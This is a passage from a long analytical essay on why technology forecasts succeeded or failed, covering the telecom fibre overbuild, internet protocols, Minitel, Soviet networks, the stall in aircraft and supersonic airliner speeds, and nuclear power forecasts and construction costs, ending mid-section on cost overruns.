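In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimates that American companies increased their long-distance fibre mileage fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Better equipment also let each strand carry 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

If internet traffic doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold in four years, but total demand for long-distance bandwidth would grow only 4.0-fold. The internet used only about 10% of that bandwidth at the end of 1997. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and private data lines used another 45% and were growing by 40% a year. If internet traffic had instead doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold and the companies would have built too little, so anyone who believed the claim of 100-day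 doubling could have thought the building boom was cautious.

Many investors also expected new capacity to create its own demand. The analyst Jack Grubman compared bandwidth to an attic, which people fill however large it is. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to North America, and it announced that afternoon traffic was reaching almost 90% of the new capacity. Daily records examined by Coffman and Odlyzko show that traffic rose by less than a third, so the network had needed more capacity, but not nearly twice as much.

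By 2002 companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States. Dreazen reports that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years and that most long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. Many estimates of total telecoms losses were around $1 trillion, according to an *Economist* article quoted in *Words Matter* (2003).

Growth in internet traffic slowed from about tenfold a year to twofold, while investors expected the faster pace to continue. Internet traffic was still growing far faster than telephone traffic.

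### The standards that governments chose

Computers need shared rules, called protocols, to exchange data. The internet uses TCP/IP, which Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn developed with American military funding after publishing the basic design in 1974. In the 1980s most governments preferred Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival set of protocols that an international standards body had begun drafting in the late 1970s. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) recounts that almost every government actively opposed adopting the internet.

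The historian Andrew Russell writes in his IEEE Spectrum article *OSI* that worldwide adoption of OSI "appeared inevitable" by the mid-1980s. IBM and other large computer makers had invested in it. The US Defense Department, which had funded TCP/IP, accepted a recommendation in 1985 to move to OSI. In 1988 the Commerce Department required government agencies to buy computers that used OSI, starting in August 1990. These decisions were reasonable at the time, since the internet was still a research network and its main backbone did not accept commercial traffic until 1992.

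OSI lost to TCP/IP largely because the committees took too long. Any interested party could help draft the standards, and companies sent delegates to protect their products. Computer engineers wanted each block of data to travel separately, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a path first, so the committees included both designs. Manufacturers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards, but could use TCP/IP for free. OSI's first chairman, Charles Bachman, had foreseen some of this in 1978, when he called the organizational problem alone "incredible".

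The network engineer Noel Chiappa thought Russell paid too much attention to the committees. In a mailing-list reply, Chiappa (2013) argued that TCP/IP already had more users, so newcomers joined the larger network and made it larger still. This probably explains why OSI could not catch up in the 1990s, but it explains the 1980s less well, because both networks then had very few users compared with the number of people who would eventually go online.

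OSI soon dropped out of most histories. Russell presented it mainly as a foil to the internet in a 2006 article, and began interviewing OSI's designers only after some of them wrote to object. Even his improved account is open to dispute, since Crocker (2013), who helped run the internet's standards process, says that an OSI protocol still had a reasonable chance in 1992 of becoming part of the internet.

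If OSI had won, people would almost certainly still have had a worldwide network for email and files. It would probably have arrived later, and telephone companies would have had more control over what people could do with it.

### Minitel and the commercial services

France had a successful public network before most people had heard of the internet. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, the French telephone authority began rolling it out nationally in 1983 and gave a free terminal to anyone with a telephone line. The free terminals started the feedback loop, because businesses wouldn't offer services without users and users wouldn't join without services. The authority collected payments through the telephone bill and passed most of the money to the companies that ran the services. By the end of the 1980s, every adult in France had access at home, at work or in a public place.

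Minitel use peaked in 1993 at more than 90 million hours. Its simple text terminals had become a limitation, and home computers with internet access were spreading. The state also had to approve each company's server, and all traffic between servers passed through a central network. Even so, 25 million people in a population of 60 million used Minitel at the end of 1999, according to a France Télécom estimate reproduced in *The Minitel*. *Minitel* (2022) treats the system as a test of whether only a decentralized, free-market network could have succeeded. Within France, a different kind of network clearly could succeed. But Minitel relied on a national monopoly that could give away terminals and bill everyone, and no organization could do that for the whole world. Several national systems might have linked up instead.

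American companies such as CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL sold online services to the public. An earlier one, The Source, kept all its content in a single computer centre in Virginia. These companies could decide what to offer, but they could not match the variety that appeared once anyone could attach a server to the internet. Those that survived ended up selling internet access.

Without the internet, the companies might eventually have joined their networks together. Their incentive to do so depends on how a network's value grows with its number of users, n, which is disputed. If two networks with a million users each connect, their combined value doubles under Metcalfe's law (n²) but rises by only 5% under the n log n rule proposed by Briscoe and colleagues. A company could easily give up a 5% gain to keep its customers from leaving for a rival. If Briscoe and colleagues are right, a single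 worldwide network was less certain than Metcalfe's law implies, and it mattered more that governments had paid for a network that nobody owned.

### The Soviet plans

Soviet scientists proposed national computer networks from 1959 onwards, but none of the plans succeeded. The first came from Anatolii Kitov, an army engineer who was apparently the first person in any country to propose a national civilian network, according to P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*. The army did not want to share its computers with civilians. In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov designed OGAS, a much larger system to manage the entire planned economy, but the government refused to fund it in 1970, according to getAbstract's summary of an essay by the historian Benjamin Peters.

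Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames fighting between Soviet institutions for the failure of OGAS, a proposed national computer network. He argues that backward technology can't be the main explanation because the military had working networks. In a passage reproduced by e-flux, he writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists", since the American government funded cooperative research while Soviet ministries competed for resources. A reviewer for Furtherfield complains that Peters uses the failure of OGAS to condemn the whole Soviet system and gives its designers too little credit.

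OGAS, the planned Soviet network, would have carried production data between factories and planners, so even a finished version would probably not have grown into a public worldwide network. The Soviet case is better evidence about whether computers lead to networks on their own, because the country had capable engineers, working military networks and an early plan, yet went thirty years without building a national civilian network.

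### Forecasts that were too low

In December 1995 Metcalfe predicted in a column for the magazine InfoWorld that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996, partly because of overload. The internet had serious outages that year, but traffic grew about tenfold. In 1997 Metcalfe put the column in a blender and ate it in front of a conference audience. His law explained why people would keep joining the internet, but it could not be used to predict whether the equipment would handle the traffic.

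In 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to recent figures for internet adoption and estimated that it would level off at about 72% of the population. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) puts current use in the United States at around 92%. That leaves about 8% of people offline, compared with the 28% Modis expected. He had called the forecast notional and warned that new data could change the curve. He could not have known from the early figures that smartphones would later let people go online without owning a computer.

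Even Coffman and Odlyzko, who were right about the rate of growth, misjudged what people would use the internet for. In 2001 they thought streaming audio and video were unlikely to dominate internet traffic, and pointed out that customers had repeatedly rejected video calls. Video now makes up most of that traffic.

A history that includes only the famous failed forecasts would make the internet seem less predictable than it was, because less famous forecasts did better. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year in the late 1960s. Forecasters around 1970 expected this to slow to 25–30% a year, and data transmission seems to have grown at about that rate for more than twenty years. The Commerce Department report that spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days also quoted experts who expected a billion internet users by 2005, which was about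 right.

### What could have gone differently

Some form of widespread computer networking was very likely. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently invented packet switching, which breaks messages into blocks and sends them separately. In the 1970s ARPA, IBM, several European telephone companies and a French research group all planned or built networks that used it. By Russell's figures, American revenue from computer communications grew about 30% a year, from $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988, before the internet's main backbone accepted commercial traffic.

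The choice of protocol was much less certain. In 1975 an international group led by Cerf proposed a packet-switching protocol to the committee that set telephone standards. The committee rejected it as too risky, and Cerf left to work with Kahn at ARPA, the American military research agency. If the committee had accepted the proposal, the world might have had an agreed protocol before work on OSI began. Instead, ARPA paid researchers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems, and in 1983 it required its contractors to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected.

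Openness mattered because ARPANET's designers did not know what people would want. Odlyzko notes that they expected the network to be more reliable than the telephone network and to use its lines more efficiently, and that neither had happened by about 2001. They had not thought email necessary, yet it became the most important service for two decades. A network that allowed only planned services might have been much less successful.

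Cheap computers alone did not produce growth as fast as the internet's. Coffman and Odlyzko report that installed computing power nearly doubled each year in the late 1980s and much of the 1990s, while traffic on private data networks grew by only about 30% a year. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies traffic by 14, and yearly doubling multiplies it by about 1,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the internet started from a much smaller base, but it suggests that with equally cheap computers and no open public network, there could have been far less traffic by 2000.

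The burst in traffic in 1995 and 1996 depended even more on timing. It left traffic 23 times higher than two years of ordinary doubling would have. It also came soon after the web's public release in 1991 and the opening of the backbone to business in 1992. If browsers, flat-rate pricing and commercial access had arrived several years apart, traffic might eventually have reached the same level, but investors would have had no two-year surge to extrapolate.

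## Aircraft speed: rapid gains until the 1960s, then almost none

In 1967 the American test pilot William Knight flew the rocket-powered X-15 about 150 times as fast as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew in 1903. No crewed aircraft other than spacecraft has gone faster since. Speeds stopped rising at different times for experimental, military and passenger aircraft, and for partly different reasons, so the table lists them separately. Mach 1 is the speed of sound, about 1,060 km/h at the height where airliners cruise.

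| Type | Aircraft | Date | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Wright Flyer | 1903 | about 48, through the air |
| Experimental | Bell X-1, first piloted supersonic level flight | 1947 | 1,127 |
| Experimental | X-15 | 1967 | 7,274 (Mach 6.7) |
| Racing | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | 1934 | 709 |
| Military | F-100 fighter | 1953 | 1,215 |
| Military | SR-71 spy plane | 1976 | 3,530 |
| Airliner, cruising | Boeing 247 | 1933 | 304 |
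| Airliner, cruising | Douglas DC-7 | 1953 | about 570 |
| Airliner, cruising | Boeing 707 | 1958 | about 900 |
| Airliner, cruising | Concorde | 1976–2003 | about 2,150 |
| Airliner, cruising | Boeing 787 | 2011 to now | about 900 |

Military speeds had nearly levelled off well before the 1976 record. The YF-12, a close relative of the SR-71, flew at 3,331 km/h in 1965, and the record rose only 6% over the next eleven years. Fighters later became slower. The F-104 of 1958 could reach Mach 2, while the F-35, which entered service in 2015, can reach Mach 1.6.

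Airliners roughly tripled their cruising speed between 1933 and 1958, a growth rate of 4.4% a year. Had that rate continued, they would now cruise at about 17,000 km/h. Apart from Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, they have stayed near 900 km/h.

### How speed paid for more speed

Governments paid for most of the early gains, because faster bombers were harder to intercept and faster fighters were needed to catch them. Airlines then bought much of the same technology. A civil version of the engine in the F-100 fighter and the B-52 bomber powered the first Boeing 707s, and Boeing developed the 707 alongside a tanker for the US Air Force. Early jets cost airlines about five times as much as the propeller aircraft they replaced, but passengers preferred them, and they flew almost 60% faster, so each could make more trips a year. Ticket sales and military orders helped pay for the next engines.

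Part of this loop weakens because each doubling of speed is worth less to passengers than the one before, even if it is no harder to achieve. On the roughly 5,500 km trip from London to New York, going from 300 to 600 km/h saves about nine hours, going from 600 to 1,200 saves less than five, and the next doubling saves little more than two. Faster aircraft don't reduce the time spent getting to the airport.

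Something similar happened to the military side of the loop. After Soviet missiles shot down a high-flying American U-2 in 1960, extra speed and height looked like a less reliable defence for bombers. Ballistic missiles could deliver a warhead faster than any aircraft, and satellites took over much of the spying. The air forces could have bought faster aircraft, but they had found other ways to do the jobs they had wanted the speed for.

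### The Air Force's trend chart

In 1953 the US Air Force's research office plotted the speeds of the fastest air vehicles, hoping to learn what kind of aircraft it should fund. Kevin Kelly tells the story on The Technium, with a speed chart from the forecaster Joseph Martino. According to the writer Damien Broderick, whom Kelly quotes, the extrapolated curve implied that machines could reach orbital speed within four years and people could reach the Moon fairly soon afterwards, if anyone wanted to pay for it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. By Kelly's account, the visionaries of 1953 had expected no landing before about 2000.

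The speeds Kelly lists don't produce this forecast. They rise from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, or about 6.5% a year. At that rate, an aircraft would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, in 2003. Starting from the 6.8 km/h that Kelly gives for the Wrights' first flight still gives a date of 1983. (That figure should be in miles per hour, and it is the speed over the ground into a strong wind.) To get 1957, the Air Force needed either to use a curve that steepened over time or to include rockets in its data.

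Kelly is wrong that a curve on paper was the only reason to expect spaceflight so soon. Rockets would have made the forecast much less surprising. German V-2 missiles reached about 5,700 km/h in 1944, and in 1946 the research group RAND told the US military that it could launch a satellite within about five years.

The curve failed after the Moon landing. In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 km/h, 33 times the speed of the F-100 in 1953. Another 16 years of growth at that pace would have taken people to 1.3 million km/h by 1985, but no crew has gone noticeably faster than Apollo 10. The curve was originally meant for planning aircraft, and it would have misled anyone who used it that way, because only rockets reached orbital speed. People retell the story because two of the predicted dates were right, so it is poor evidence of how well such curves predict.

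Kelly also quotes Carl Anderson, an IBM engineer, as saying in 2009 that aircraft performance grew exponentially "until they reached the speed of sound". This is about right for airliners. But in the twenty years after the X-1 passed Mach 1, experimental aircraft reached more than six times its speed, so anyone watching them in 1960 had no reason to think the sound barrier marked the end of the gains.

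### What people expected of supersonic airliners

A speaker on Aviation Week's podcast *Check 6 Revisits* explains why supersonic airliners seemed so close around 1960. Within the previous decade, crossing continents at Mach 0.7 or 0.8 had gone from a novelty to a routine, so another such step within ten or twenty years seemed natural.

Forecasters expected supersonic airliners to sell in large numbers. In 1959 a British government committee estimated a market for 150 to 500 of them and recommended starting work without delay. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the American programme from 1963, later expected sales of about 500 by 1990. Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 places in the queue for Boeing's design, the 2707, by 1969. Boeing put the cockpit of its 747 above the main deck partly so that the nose could open for freight, because it expected supersonic aircraft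 to take over much of the passenger traffic. Airlines eventually flew only 14 Concordes, while Boeing built more than 1,500 of its 747s.

Some well-informed people had doubted the forecasts from the start. Douglas Aircraft warned the Air Force that a supersonic airliner would need almost unlimited resources and might never make money, and later declined to compete for the American contract. Clarence Johnson, the head of Lockheed's secret projects division, also had a low opinion of the idea. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was convinced that the aircraft would never be profitable. He also had a reason for caution that few others had, because he knew that the A-12, the secret predecessor of the SR-71, had run into unforeseen problems with each increase in speed above Mach 2.

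Historians quote these warnings because they look decisive now. But Boeing's engineers knew the same aerodynamics as Douglas's, and 26 airlines had reserved aircraft, though a reservation was much cheaper than a purchase. A fair estimate in 1963 would probably have been that commercial failure had a good chance, perhaps better than even, but was not nearly certain.

### Drag, heat and fuel

As an aircraft approaches Mach 1, shock waves form on its wings and drag rises steeply. For most airliners this begins around Mach 0.85, so they cruise just below that speed.

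Drag remains high above the speed of sound. In level flight, thrust must equal drag, which is the aircraft's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. That ratio was about 17 for a cruising 747 and about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2, so Concorde needed about 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne of aircraft. Its fuel was so heavy that passengers and cargo made up only about 6% of its weight, compared with 20% for a 747. Concorde's engines were very efficient at Mach 2, which partly offset the extra drag, but it still burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. If its range had been 2% shorter, it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

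Heat limits speed in a different way. Air brought to rest against the nose of an aircraft warms up according to

T = T₀(1 + 0.2M²)

where T₀ is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number. At cruising height the air is at about −56 °C, or 217 K. The formula gives −25 °C at Mach 0.85, 117 °C at Mach 2 and 334 °C at Mach 3. Ordinary aircraft aluminium loses strength not far above the Mach 2 figure, so the British and French designers stopped there. A Mach 3 airliner would have needed titanium or steel, which were harder to work with and much less familiar.

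None of this was an absolute limit, since the X-15 and the SR-71 flew much faster, but those aircraft didn't have to make money carrying passengers. An airliner also had to last about 30,000 flight hours, compared with about 6,000 for a military jet, and in 1963 no aircraft had yet spent more than an hour at Mach 2.

Meanwhile, subsonic airliners kept improving. Airlines began flying the 747 in 1970. With about 370 seats at 900 km/h, it could produce some 330,000 seat-kilometres an hour, while Concorde, with 100 seats at 2,150 km/h, produced 215,000. The 747 also used new engines with large front fans, which saved a lot of fuel but would have created too much drag at Mach 2. Much of the money and engineering effort that had gone into making airliners faster now went into making them bigger and cheaper to run.

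### The Oklahoma City tests

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave behind it, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. From February to July 1964, the FAA had military jets fly over Oklahoma City about eight times a day, producing 1,253 booms, to find out whether the public would put up with them. According to Slate (2014), the city should have been unusually tolerant because it had a large air force base, a quarter of its jobs were in aircraft manufacturing, and its Chamber of Commerce gave a dinner to celebrate its selection. Even so, residents made 655 complaints in the first week.

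Later accounts give these tests a large role. CNN's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) calls them "a major catalyst" in the end of supersonic travel over the United States. A radio report by Rachel Hopkin largely credits the city's residents with sparing Americans daily sonic booms.

The original survey is more ambiguous. Interviewers questioned almost 3,000 adults three times during the tests. In *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, Borsky reported that the share who said they could learn to live with eight booms a day fell from over 90% to 81% and then 73%, while the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%. He still concluded that an overwhelming majority could accept the booms. A supporter of the programme could have quoted the 73%. An opponent could have replied that if flights exposed 50 million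 Americans to booms, the 27% who did not say they could live with them would be 13.5 million people.

It is also unclear why people became less tolerant. The booms' average pressure rose from 1.13 to 1.60 pounds per square foot during the tests, and Borsky thought this explained most of the change. But an official commentary printed with the survey pointed out that the FAA had deliberately weakened the booms for part of July, with no visible effect on public reaction. If people were simply getting tired of the noise, acceptance would have kept falling if the tests had continued past six months. No one tested regular booms at night either.

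Complaints were a poor guide to opinion in either direction. Fewer than 5% of residents called the FAA's complaint office, but 70% didn't know where to complain. People also filed 4,530 damage claims, although, according to the commentary, the instrumented test houses showed no discernible damage.

When the 1964 Oklahoma City tests began, the armed forces and government agencies had been studying sonic booms over American cities since 1956, according to NASA. In earlier tests over St. Louis, 90% of the residents interviewed said the booms interfered with their lives in some way, and 35% found them annoying. The Oklahoma City tests probably strengthened an objection that would have become serious anyway.

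### Cancellation, the ban and Concorde

Boeing had won the American contract with a design whose wings swung forward for landing and back for supersonic flight. The mechanism was too heavy, and in 1968 the company abandoned it and started a new design. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. The FAA's *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight* attributes the decision to high costs and slow development. The Senate voted 51 to 46, so three senators changing sides would have reversed the result.

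In 1973 the FAA banned civil flights faster than Mach 1 over American land. The order of events suggests the ban was not the main reason Concorde failed to sell. Pan Am and TWA, its most important American customers, dropped their options that January, before the ban and before oil prices quadrupled the following winter. But they could see a ban coming, so the dates don't rule out a large effect.

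Britain and France kept developing Concorde largely because their 1962 treaty had no exit clause. By 1973 spending had reached about five times the original estimate of £150–170 million. They built 20 Concordes, including prototypes, and their national airlines were the only buyers. British Airways eventually earned an operating profit on its Concorde flights, but only after the government had written off the development cost and most of the purchase price. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people, and had no successor.

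### Whether subsidy or different rules would have kept speeds rising

The engineer J. Storrs Hall gives the best-known version of the regulatory explanation in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, first published in 2018. Hall observes that American energy use per person rose for generations and levelled off in the 1970s, and that most of the technologies earlier forecasters wrongly expected, such as fast personal travel, needed a lot of energy. He thinks engineers could have built many of them, and blames regulation, lawsuits and a culture that had turned against using energy. He makes a similar case about nuclear reactors.

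The link with energy doesn't support regulation over cost as an explanation, because fast flight uses a lot of fuel and expensive oil would have held it back under any rules. Hall's argument works better for small private aircraft. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, after lawsuits had made insurance very expensive. But those aircraft were mostly slow, and their decline can't explain why airliners still fly at the speed of a 707.

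Airlines have also had chances to buy slightly faster aircraft that stayed within the legal speed limit. The Convair 990 of 1961 was faster than the 707 but burned more fuel, and Convair sold only 37. In 2001 Boeing offered the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98, just under the limit. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped it and used much of the technology in the 787. These cases show that airlines wouldn't pay much for an extra 10% or 15% of speed, but they leave open whether anyone would pay for Mach 2, which could halve the length of a trip.

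The Soviet Union came close to testing supersonic passenger service with full subsidy and no overland ban. Its Tu-144 carried passengers at supersonic speed between Moscow and Alma-Ata, almost entirely over land, but Aeroflot ended the service in 1978 after 55 passenger flights. The Tu-144 was unreliable and very noisy inside, so a better aircraft might have lasted longer on the same route.

The American ban is a stronger argument for Hall's side. It limited speed instead of noise, so even a perfectly quiet supersonic airliner could not legally have crossed the country at supersonic speed. That removed much of the reward for reducing the noise, possibly for decades. With a noise limit from 1973, companies might have developed quieter aircraft much sooner.

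If three senators had voted the other way in 1971, Boeing would probably have finished its prototypes and might have sold some Mach 2.7 airliners. Without the overland ban, airlines might have bought several dozen Concordes. In either case, passengers would have had one large jump in speed. Continued growth would have required another jump, to Mach 4 or 5, which would have meant hotter structures and more fuel to save perhaps an hour and a half on an Atlantic crossing. It is hard to see who would have paid for that, so regulation probably affected how fast airliners fly today much more than whether their speed would keep growing.

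### The revival of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew its XB-1 test aircraft past Mach 1. CNN describes the XB-1 as the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier. The aircraft also achieved "Mach cutoff", in which the sonic boom bends upwards and never reaches the ground. This happens because sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature, so with 15 °C at the surface and −56 °C at altitude, sound travels √(288/217), or about 1.15, times as fast at the surface. In still air, an aircraft cruising below about Mach 1.15 is therefore slower than the speed of sound at ground level, and its boom bends upwards before reaching the ground.

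NASA is trying another method with the X-59, whose long, thin shape should turn the boom into a much softer thump. NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) reports that the aircraft first flew faster than sound on June 5, 2026. Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reports that it reached Mach 1.4 a week later, which is well below the speed Concorde reached in 1970.

The rules are changing as well. A presidential order in June 2025 gave the FAA until December 3 of that year to repeal the ban, but the agency did not publish a proposal until July 2, 2026. CNN reports that the agency hopes to finish the new standards by mid-2027. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* explains that the proposal would let aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure of their booms at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot.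 The House has also passed a bill to end the ban, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July.

The proposed limit is between a tenth and a fifteenth of the average sonic boom pressure in Oklahoma City, so the FAA isn't assuming that people have grown more tolerant. An airliner that relied on Mach cutoff could fly over land about a third faster than today's jets, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the doubling Concorde offered over the ocean.

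This gives some support to the regulatory account, since companies and NASA are building aircraft that would have had little commercial use under the old rule. But Boom and NASA started both aircraft years before the 2025 order, and modern computer simulation has made quiet designs easier, so the rule change can't be the only cause. E&E News (2025) reported that changes in major markets could raise demand for supersonic jets from about a dozen to as many as 240, and that Boom had announced deals for 130. Fuel remains a problem, however. The same report said the sustainable fuel Boom plans to use would be uneconomic for most airlines, and the Museum of Flight's *Seattle's Supersonic Legacy* (2025) warns that fuel needs may keep the new projects grounded.

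If the ban ends in 2027 and airlines buy only a few supersonic jets over the following fifteen years, cost will look like the better explanation. Sales in the hundreds would support Hall's explanation, though even those jets would probably be slower than Concorde.

### What kept improving

Aircraft speed stalled, although airlines, manufacturers and governments had all expected it to keep rising. Air travel still improved in other ways. New airliners burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2014 than in 1968, and fares fell substantially after adjusting for inflation.

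Safety improved even more. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years, and nearly all of the improvement came after airliners had stopped getting faster. A forecaster who chose in 1965 to track deaths per flight would have seen decades of steady exponential progress.

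## Nuclear power: expected growth and rising costs

In 1975 the world's nuclear power stations had a capacity of about 92 gigawatts (GW), where one gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, forecast 3,600 GW by 2000, with a maximum of 5,300 GW. Actual capacity in 2000 was 350 GW. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, expected 850 to 1,400 GW in the United States alone. According to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, the country had 99 GW in 1994, and only one more reactor started up there before 2000.

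Forecasts of nuclear power for 2000 fell steadily as the year approached. The later figures come from Krymm and Charpentier, in *Nuclear Power Development*, and from the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007).

| Year of forecast | World capacity expected in 2000 (GW) |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 3,600 (maximum 5,300) |
| 1980 | 1,030–1,650 |
| 1985 | 502–702 |
| 1990 | 404–430 |
| 1995 | 367–375 |
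| Actual | 350 |

The 1974 forecast allowed for a large slowdown in growth, though it may look like a simple extrapolation. Capacity had grown 13-fold between 1965 and 1975, or 29% a year, but reaching 3,600 GW required only 16% a year.

Much of the error came from overestimating the world's total generating capacity. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear power to make up close to 40% of that capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The total in 2000 was 3,165 GW, and nuclear power made up 11% of it. The forecast was too high by a factor of 2.8 for total capacity and 3.6 for nuclear power's share. Even if nuclear power had reached the expected 40% share, its capacity would have been only about 1,270 GW.

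Other energy forecasters made the same mistake about demand. An article from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences compares several model forecasts from the early 1970s with the energy the United States actually used in 2000, and nearly all of them were far too high. The one forecast that came close was meant to show how renewable energy could power the country, not to predict what would happen. Anyone who now says people should have believed that forecast is choosing it because it turned out well.

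Forecasts didn't always improve as forecasters got more information. In 1962 American forecasters expected the country to have 40 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980. They raised the figure to 95 GW in 1966 and 151 GW in 1971, then cut it to 102 GW in 1974. All of North America had 56 GW in 1980, so the 1962 forecast was the most accurate. The later forecasters had seen a boom in orders and took it as evidence of how many reactors utilities would finish.

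### The expected loop

Supporters of nuclear power expected growth to lower its cost. They thought each new reactor would give builders more practice, larger reactors would cost less per unit of power, and lower costs would bring more orders. In the early 1960s reactors were small and expensive, and utilities didn't want to risk paying for the first large ones.

*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) describes how manufacturers tried to start the loop themselves. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt, which made it cheaper than a coal plant there. By one account, its engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but to break even if they built two more like it, because costs would fall with experience. Westinghouse offered similar prices. By mid-1966 the two companies had sold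 13 of these "turnkey" plants, so called because the manufacturer handed over a finished plant.

The AEC later estimated that the 13 plants cost $2.33 billion, compared with a combined price of $1.25 billion. Montgomery and Quirk treat the estimate as an educated guess, but they have little doubt that the losses were large.

Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Most of the orders after the middle of 1966 had no fixed price. At the end of 1967, the nine reactors in commercial operation in the United States had a combined capacity of only 1 GW. Hardly anyone had built a large reactor, so the boom was based on savings that people expected to come with experience.

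Utilities had reasons to buy reactors besides the turnkey prices. They wanted protection against rising coal prices, and regulators let them earn more profit when they invested more capital. Westinghouse blamed its losses mainly on changes after 1966, including a jump in annual labour cost growth from about 5% to 30%, which neither side had foreseen. The claim that the turnkey prices tricked the utilities is therefore too simple.

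The learning rate measures how much cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles. If a plant costs C per kilowatt now and the learning rate is L, it costs C(1 − L)^n after n doublings. *Nuclear power learning rates* (Lang, 2016) estimates an American rate of 23% until about 1970 and −94% afterwards. Suppose a plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt when builders have installed 10 GW. At a rate of 23%, the cost falls to $770 at 20 GW, $593 at 40 GW and $457 at 80 GW. At −94%, it rises to $1,940, then $3,764, then about $7,300. The rate can be negative even if experience helped, because other causes may have raised costs by more than experience lowered them.

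### What the cost studies found

*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) calculates the cost of electricity from 99 American reactors, including construction, financing and operation. It compares the results with estimates for the next generation of reactors, and argues that estimates far from the historical median need strong justification. This is a reference class argument, and later events supported it. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were originally expected to cost about $14 billion, but the total had passed $30 billion by the time the second entered service in 2024.

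American regulators and utilities changed designs constantly, so costs may have risen because of how the United States ran its industry. France seemed to offer a test because it had one state-owned utility, stable rules and a few standard designs. But in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) found that costs had risen there too, by a factor of about 3.5 between the units of 1974 and those built after 1990. Grubler called this "negative learning by doing".

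Two years later the French national auditor published actual construction costs, some of which Grubler had to estimate. Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* and found that costs had risen less than he calculated, and that they fell as builders repeated a reactor of the same size and type. This evidence suggests that French engineers did learn, but lost much of the benefit when they moved to larger and more complicated reactors.

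For *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much less in most of the other countries than in the United States, and in some periods they fell. The clearest example was South Korea, which started late and repeated its designs. Lovering and colleagues concluded that there was "no inherent cost escalation trend" in nuclear technology. Lovering and Nordhaus worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power. In a summary with the same title, the institute fairly points out that earlier studies covered less than a third of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010.

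Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected strongly in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016). They criticised Lovering and her co-authors for using "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction, and accused them of ignoring problems with the French data and including misleading figures for early experimental reactors.

Including interest can make a large difference to the measured cost of a plant. Montgomery and Quirk report that interest rose from about 17% of the cost of an American plant to nearly 30% by 1978, because construction took longer. If the overnight cost stayed the same, that change alone would raise the total by 19%. Overnight cost is a reasonable measure of whether builders got better at building, but it can't explain on its own why utilities stopped ordering plants, because they had to pay the interest too.

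The objection about early reactors is a more serious problem for claims about learning. Small experimental plants cost a lot per kilowatt, so costs will appear to fall quickly when larger plants follow, even if nobody has learned anything. But the objection hardly applies to South Korea, which bought full-size commercial reactors from the start. The data therefore still support a modest version of Lovering and colleagues' main conclusion, that costs don't have to rise everywhere. They are much weaker evidence that costs would naturally have kept falling.

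### Which costs rose

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the costs of 107 American plants and divides the increase between 1976 and 1987 among 61 categories of spending. Later plants of a nominally standard design cost more than the first.

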